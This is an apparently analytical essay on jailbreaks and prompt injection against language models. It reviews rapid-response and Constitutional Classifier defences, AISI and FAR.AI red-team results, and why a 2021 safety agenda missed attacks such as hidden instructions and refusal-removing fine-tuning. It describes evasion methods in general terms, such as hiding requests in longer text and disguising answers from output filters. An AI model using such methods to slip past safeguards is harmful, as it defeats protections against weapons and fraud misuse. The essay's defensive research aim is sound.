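Peng and colleagues tested one for language models later that year. They gave a defender one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each strategy, and the defender used these, along with harmless requests, to retrain a filter that checks users' prompts.

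With the best method, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions the defender had not seen by a factor of more than 15. After retraining, the average success rate across both groups was 12% without the invented variations and about 1.3% with the full number of them.

The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger in real use, because the researchers drew the harmless training and test requests from the same collection of conversations. The modified attacks were also similar to ones the defender had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would block a completely new kind of attack.

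Rapid response also does not prevent the harm an attack causes before anyone notices it. Suppose criminals use a new jailbreak 100 times a day to write fraudulent emails, and the developer takes three days to discover it and one more to retrain the filter. The criminals get 400 answers before the new filter is ready, however good it is. Developers may be able to tolerate 400 fraudulent emails, but not one answer that helps someone build a weapon. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that attackers who know how the response system works might design attacks around it.

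### Filters that developers keep rebuilding

Anthropic has both prepared for attacks in advance and repeatedly repaired its defenses. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters trained on artificial examples, which a model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The filters required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real users' queries.

Further testing showed that attackers could hide a harmful request inside a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output filter, which checked answers without the questions, missed it. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that checks the answer together with the question. They then reduced the computation needed by checking all traffic with a small filter and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first check and passes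 on about 5.5% of traffic.

Anthropic paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attackers' queries | Computing cost | Real users' queries refused |
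|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the previous generation. That generation's refusal rate in the table is lower than the original 0.38% because Cunningham and colleagues tested their own newer build of it.

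On a service that handles a million queries a day, lowering the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would cut refusals from 3,800 a day to 500, some of them presumably justified.

The evidence for better protection is thinner. If the final system had been no better than the previous generation, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, where attackers found eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate. But the questions, rewards and protected models changed between some of the tests.

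In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, no one in the programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system. No one in the programme found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of such jailbreaks for the final system may therefore be partly due to who was attacking it.

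A filter can hinder attackers even when they get past it, because the disguises they use can make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to a test of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to use such disguises therefore makes the model less useful to them, though they may find others that reduce accuracy less.

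### Hours instead of success rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by trying to break them. It has found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By that measure alone, safeguards have made no progress.

Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well, so comparing success rates would not show the roughly fortyfold increase in the time needed.

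Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that carries out these attacks, calls time a rough measure in *State of Jailbreaks* and credits the improvement more to companies' investment in safeguards than to smarter models. The improvement is also narrow, since one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer who prepares thoroughly for one danger may leave a model almost undefended against others, much as training image classifiers too hard against one distortion left them vulnerable to others.

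Safeguards against using models for hacking have been less durable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, and that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks it learned about.

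In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or hacking attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It also published a minimum standard that it says uses only defences some developers already run, so the developers of the less secure models could have protected them better with existing methods.

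AISI's success against GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's result. AISI's testers are specialists and may have had more help, so an outsider would probably need longer to succeed. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, model versions without some guardrails, and the ability to switch off certain protections during tests.

Hours of human work can also understate the total effort behind an attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the AISI team using its own software to send a model thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has automated an attack that took experts days to invent, the next person may need far less time to carry it out.

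### Why preparation and repair work better together

Suppose an attacker needs H hours to find a working jailbreak and the developer needs T hours to discover and block it. If the attacker starts looking for a new one each time, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

T / (H + T)

Here, H is either 10 minutes or seven hours, the two times AISI reported for biological safeguards, and T is either a day or an hour.

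| | Repair takes a day | Repair takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes** | 99% | 86% |
| **Finding a jailbreak takes 7 hours** | 77% | 12.5% |

Better preparation alone cuts the attacker's share from 99% to 77%, and faster repair alone cuts it to 86%. Together they cut it to 12.5%. Real attackers can store up several jailbreaks or share them, so the true figures would be worse for the developer, but slowing the search still keeps a repair useful for longer.

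The experiments support combining general preparation with rapid repair more than relying on either alone. General preparation has provided partial protection, but AISI has reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Rapid repair worked well in Peng and colleagues' tests, but only after the defender had seen a successful attack. The agenda recommended both approaches, and OpenAI and Anthropic now combine them. OpenAI, for example, retests Astra against old jailbreaks and has a team on call around the clock for new ones. It also warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

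The combination depends on the developer's control of the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, an attacker who finds one working jailbreak can keep using it indefinitely.

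## Why were these threats missed, and can threats be forecast?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* named the poisoning of web data, and its general advice covered altered images and repeated queries. It described only parts of the attacks that use fine-tuning, hidden instructions or tasks split into pieces. It may have missed these because, like most work in the field, it treated classifiers as the typical system, or because the systems that people later attacked did not exist yet. A defender of the agenda could also argue that it missed nothing, because an agenda should set directions for research and leave others to identify particular attacks.

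### Reasoning from classifiers

Carlini returned to the difference between classifiers and language models in 2025 with Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr. They revised their argument for a 2026 conference under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that the problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones, which were also unsolved.

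An attack on a classifier f succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ y(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is a picture, y(x) its right label, δ the attacker's change and ε the limit on that change. Researchers needed the limit because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake.

An attack on a language model succeeds if the attacker finds any input x for which

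H(f(x)) = 1

where H is a judgement that the answer is harmful. A model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types, so a limit on changes to the input serves no purpose. Researchers also have no agreed H. Many use another language model as the judge, which can flatter a defence. If a defender's output filter works much like the judge, it will block nearly everything the judge would have counted, and the score will not reveal the harm that both of them miss.

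The actions that tests allowed an attacker to take also changed. In the strongest tests on classifiers, the attacker could read every parameter but not change any. Rando and colleagues explain in a footnote that fine-tuning would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, because the attacker could just train it to be inaccurate. But fine-tuning is useful to someone who wants forbidden information from a language model, and that attacker doesn't need the model to stay good at anything else. Applying the classifier rules to language models would have excluded this attacker.

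The difficulty of defining these threats explains why they were missed less well than these changed rules do. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties and check six research areas for them. Only poisoning has all seven, yet it is the threat that the agenda described best. They also acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, because a tester can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email. Hidden instructions are easy to describe in a sentence, without a formula. But a classifier cannot act on them, so a stranger who gains access to its input can cause nothing worse than a wrong label.

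By 2022, some researchers already recognised that the standard attacker was unrealistic. *Ares* (2022) called the threat model in most earlier work "unmotivating" to people who build machine learning systems, and quoted one organisation's view that the whole subject "looks futuristic". In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

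In an essay from the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author explain why Hendrycks still concentrated on pictures. Automated attacks on pictures were very strong, while those on text were weaker. The two writers expected attackers to become more powerful as models became more intelligent, so they wanted defenders to practise against the strongest attacks available. The essay also warns that attack budgets could be large, a warning missing from the agenda's remark about limited queries. One criticism it lists is that little knowledge seemed to pass between research on pictures and research on text.

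That criticism turned out to matter, because Rando and colleagues report that people writing attacks by hand still found worse failures in language models than automated searches did, often through role-play or long conversations. Research on images did prepare Carlini and others to attack vision-language models in 2023, but a defender who had practised only against calculated pixel changes would have been poorly prepared for handwritten attacks. Automated attacks may be catching up, as AISI's automated jailbreaks suggest.

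### Targets that did not exist yet

ChatGPT came out after the agenda, and agents that read email and run code came later still. Researchers then found the new attacks quickly. For example, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection about three months after ChatGPT's release.

Three of the agenda's co-authors later moved to the new targets. Besides the work on pictures, Carlini helped design CaMeL, the defence against hidden instructions, and Steinhardt helped show how attackers could combine two safe models. Hendrycks co-wrote the papers that introduced TAR and representation rerouting. The missing targets therefore look like a better explanation for the gaps than a lack of interest or skill.

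However, an agenda can discuss systems that nobody has built, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" did. It described a hypothetical assistant with a credit card and a hypothetical model that made bomb-making instructions easy to obtain. It covered how the assistant might go wrong by accident, but not whether people other than its user might write to it. GPT-3 had also been in use since 2020. Goodside showed two years later that it would follow instructions inside a text it was supposed to translate, although its newer versions had by then become better at following instructions of any kind.

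Comparing the threats helps distinguish between the two explanations. The table includes the poisoning example and uses September 2021 as the date for the targets.

| Threat | Grade | Had researchers done this to classifiers? | Did the target exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | Named | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated requests | Covered | Yes | Partly: private models, but without trained refusals |
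| Altered pictures | Covered | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Adjacent | No | Partly: fine-tuning services, but no refusals to remove |
| Hidden instructions | Adjacent | No | Partly: voice assistants, but few agents |
| Split-up tasks | Adjacent | No | Partly: private models, but without trained refusals |

The lack of systems to attack in 2021 doesn't fully explain the grades. No chatbot with safeguards accepted pictures then, yet altered pictures got a better grade than fine-tuning, for which a commercial service already existed. The three threats that researchers already knew from work on classifiers got the three better grades. Picking three of the six at random would produce that match only one time in 20.

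The match is still less impressive than it looks. The grades give special weight to the attacker's permitted actions, so a document about classifiers was bound to score well wherever the same actions carried over. Readable words in pictures are also an exception to the pattern, because OpenAI's researchers had fooled CLIP with a handwritten label six months before the agenda, yet the agenda is graded only "adjacent" on that attack. And people could already copy a private classifier by collecting its answers to many ordinary inputs, which somewhat resembles splitting up a task.

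The missing targets probably explain why the attacks became prominent when they did, but the habit of reasoning from classifiers better explains which attacks the agenda came close to describing.

### Does an agenda need to name attacks?

A research agenda that tried to predict every attack would age badly. Hendrycks and his coauthors called theirs non-exhaustive, asked for work on attacks that nobody had specified, and recommended defences that adapt. Developers now do much of what they recommended, with some success. On this view, it is unfair to criticise the agenda for not mentioning email, because its general recommendations were meant to cover attacks it did not name.

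Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks, finding weaknesses in real systems and understanding the science, and ask authors to state which one they have. This distinction helps this defence, because someone studying the science may reasonably choose a simplified problem that is easy to measure. They also present the opposing view that small-perturbation research was useful in this way, as a test that any robust system would have to pass before it faced harder ones.

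The agenda was specific about the attacks it anticipated. It warned that people could plant poisoned data on Flickr, GitHub or Twitter, which is as specific as warning that they could plant instructions in an email. Its general advice could also mislead. The advice to look for unusual behaviour would have led researchers away from attacks that split a harmful task into pieces, because each piece looks ordinary.

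The agenda also took a narrow view of unforeseen attacks, treating them as new ways of altering an input. The tests that Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped build used distortions held back until evaluation, such as fog and snow, but the same outsider could have produced all of them. Several later surprises came from people in new positions, such as an owner who retrains the model or a stranger whose message the model reads. A general instruction to consider everyone who can influence a system would have covered both cases, and it would have been short and would not have become outdated.

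The defence therefore holds for altered pictures and repeated requests, where the agenda's directions led towards the right research. For the other threats, it excuses the agenda's lack of detail but not its failure to suggest a relevant research direction.

### What forecasters have predicted

In August 2021, before the agenda appeared, Steinhardt's research group launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams), Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) and CIFAR-10 (classifying small photographs, in this case altered to fool the system).

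| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that models were gaining abilities faster than they were becoming safe. But the robustness forecast was off by only 3.8 points, compared with 37.6 for MATH.

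The contest question specified what the attacker could do. Forecasters had to predict how well models would resist an attack that researchers had studied for years, but they were not asked whether that attack would still matter. A forecaster could have predicted 66.6% exactly without foreseeing that people would soon hide instructions in web pages.

The next review, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), covered only MATH and MMLU, so the published evidence on robustness comes from a single year. Steinhardt's registered personal forecasts for 2023 did well, with the MATH result of 69.6% at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated what each would add, but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. The review concludes that forecasters should leave room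 for "other" causes. Lists of possible attackers likewise need to allow for attackers nobody has thought of.

A larger tournament in 2022 gathered forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, on subjects from climate to weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. Accuracy on these short-term questions was not clearly related to people's views on the largest long-term risks, so a good record of predicting benchmark results is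 little help in deciding whose warnings to believe.

Extending a trend can forecast a threat only if the trend has already begun. As of September 2021, no attacks on email agents had been published, so this method would have given a forecast of zero for 2023.

The closest thing to a scored forecast of threats comes from a survey of 421 people about 2025, which Epoch AI analysed with two other groups. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in hacking, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. A standard way to score such forecasts is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened, and lower is better. These three score

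(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.258

while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but their reasons are informative. OpenAI's definition of high risk could be met in two ways: a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could help someone with basic training create a threat at all. Many forecasters argued that inventing a new threat would be hard, and gave too little weight to help for beginners.

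The survey also asked about persuasion, but nobody could score the answers because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Threat categories can change within months, much sooner than benchmark definitions, which last for years.

Later reviews mostly also found that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem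 on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

People who make bold public predictions may instead overestimate progress. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed a convenience sample of forecasts about 2025 and found that most had done so, though people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make such predictions. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

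Overconfidence is also common. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Carlini urged readers to make falsifiable predictions in public, which the 2021 agenda had not done.

Almost all of these forecasts concern abilities, money or public opinion, but State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes one about an attack. It predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights, or parameters, of a closed model. This prediction can be proved wrong because it gives a goal, a target and a deadline. But someone has to think of an attack before anyone can forecast it, and in 2021 that was most of the difficulty in forecasting hidden instructions.

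### How quickly the lists caught up

If forecasting fails, a defender can still learn of new attacks from a good list. The best-documented case is hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language model applications in summer 2023. On 4 January 2024, NIST, the American standards agency, published the first edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. A security researcher quoted by SecurityWeek praised it for covering the different forms of prompt injection, including the indirect one.

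| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | The agenda's last revision does not mention the attack |
| September 2022 | Goodside posts direct injections, and Willison names them |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues demonstrate the indirect form |
| August 2023 | OWASP publishes its first list for language model applications |
| January 2024 | NIST publishes its first edition |
| March 2025 | NIST publishes a revised edition that also covers agents |

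OWASP added the attack about six months after the indirect demonstration, and NIST about eleven months after it. That is quick for bodies that have to consult others. A company that started work when the NIST edition appeared would still have been early, since criminals were still developing tools for the attack in 2026. In June 2022, there was no such demonstration to add to the agenda. The studies of altered pictures and fine-tuning came in 2023, and those of repeated and split-up requests against language models came in 2024.

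NIST's second edition came out on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Davies of AISI was one of its authors. Vassilev says its updates include agents and supply chain attacks, which tamper with the components a system is built from. Vassilev also counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or about nine a day. Most will never matter to a company's security staff, so a list of attacks has to be selective to be useful.

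A list of threats also may not show how much work remains on each one. Both lists included hidden instructions by January 2024, but every model in the 2026 competition still followed some of them.

### Starting from what a model will be connected to

To identify threats before someone demonstrates them, defenders can start by forecasting how people will use models. For each expected use, they can ask who can write to each input, who can change the model, and who is harmed if it misbehaves. A threat is likely wherever someone can influence the system and gain from harm to others.

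The last question would have exposed harmful fine-tuning, because a person who removes a language model's refusals usually passes the harm on to others.

The parts of this method had been published before the agenda. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues told researchers to start from a real system. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that the harm and how an attacker causes it depend on the setting. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that people who secure ordinary software already deal with unpredictable bugs and code that is hard to interpret, so some of their practices should carry over to machine learning.

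The table applies the questions to systems that a well-informed reader could have expected in 2021.

| Expected system | Who can write to its inputs | Who can change the model | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that reads mail and spends money | The user, and anyone who can send mail | The developer | The user |
| Text model with a fine-tuning service | The customer | The developer, and the customer through training data | People the customer targets |
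| Chatbot that accepts pictures | The user, and whoever made the picture | The developer | The user, or people the user targets |
| Private text model sold by the query | Any customer, from any number of accounts | The developer | People the customer targets |

Of the missed threats, fine-tuning attacks were the easiest to foresee. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3, and the Stanford report had discussed the service a few weeks before the agenda came out. The agenda advised developers to remove dangerous abilities from their models. A reader could have anticipated the attack by asking whether customers could train those abilities back in. It was less obvious that developers would leave dangerous knowledge in their models and train them to refuse harmful requests, or that fine-tuning on ten examples would be enough to undo that training.

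The method would also have drawn attention to hidden instructions. The agenda's flight assistant spends the user's money, and to be useful it has to read text written by airlines and hotels. Asking who writes those pages shows that strangers with something to gain can write text the assistant will read, though not whether the model would obey them. An engineer in 2021 might have assumed that developers would keep instructions separate from data, as Willison still hoped in September 2022. The table would have given that engineer a reason to test the assumption, and GPT-3 was available for the experiment.

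The method adds less for pictures, because the agenda already covered a user who alters pixels. Asking who made the picture would have added a second attacker, who places words where someone else's assistant will read them. The forecast that chatbots would accept pictures was reasonable after CLIP, though few people would have guessed it would take only two years.

Attacks that use many queries show the method's limits. In the table, customers can write "from any number of accounts", but that phrase draws heavily on the studies of 2026, and a version written in 2021 might have said only "customers". Even with the phrase, the questions cover one system at a time, so they would miss an attacker who combines two developers' models. The method needs a further question about what someone could assemble from harmless answers, which is easy to add now that researchers have demonstrated the attack.

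The choice of rows also relied partly on hindsight. A reader in 2021 might have listed household robots, medical scanners and self-driving cars before an email assistant. Twenty plausible systems with three inputs each, and four kinds of people who might write to each input, make 240 combinations. A defender would have to rank them, perhaps by how much authority the system has and how easily a stranger can reach it. An assistant that can spend money and receives mail from anyone would rank high on both. But the table's four rows leave out the combinations that never led to attacks, so they don't show how much time a defender would have wasted on those.

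The method depends more on what people will build than on when they will build it. This is an advantage, because forecasters have been poor at predicting dates and have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. An assistant that reads mail has the same possible attackers whether it arrives in 2023 or 2035. A defender who expects it later than it arrives will have less time to prepare, but will still prepare for the right attackers.

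AI may eventually help with the ranking. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But the ranking needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely theft becomes if companies connect their assistants to outside email. About a year before Alexander's report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander adds that the forecasters' success does not extend to AI progress. Earlier in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

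A fair test of the method would use systems that are not yet common, such as AI agents that shop or trade shares for people. The State of AI Report's open forecasts for 2027 cover both. It predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something, and that a regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal share price on many people's trading agents acting alike. Sellers write much of what a shopping agent reads, and the buyer or the card company bears the loss. Anyone who publishes financial news can reach thousands of trading agents at once, and the losses may fall on investors who use no agent. A defender could list the likely attackers for both systems today, without the benefit of hindsight, give probabilities and dates, and score the list in a few years.
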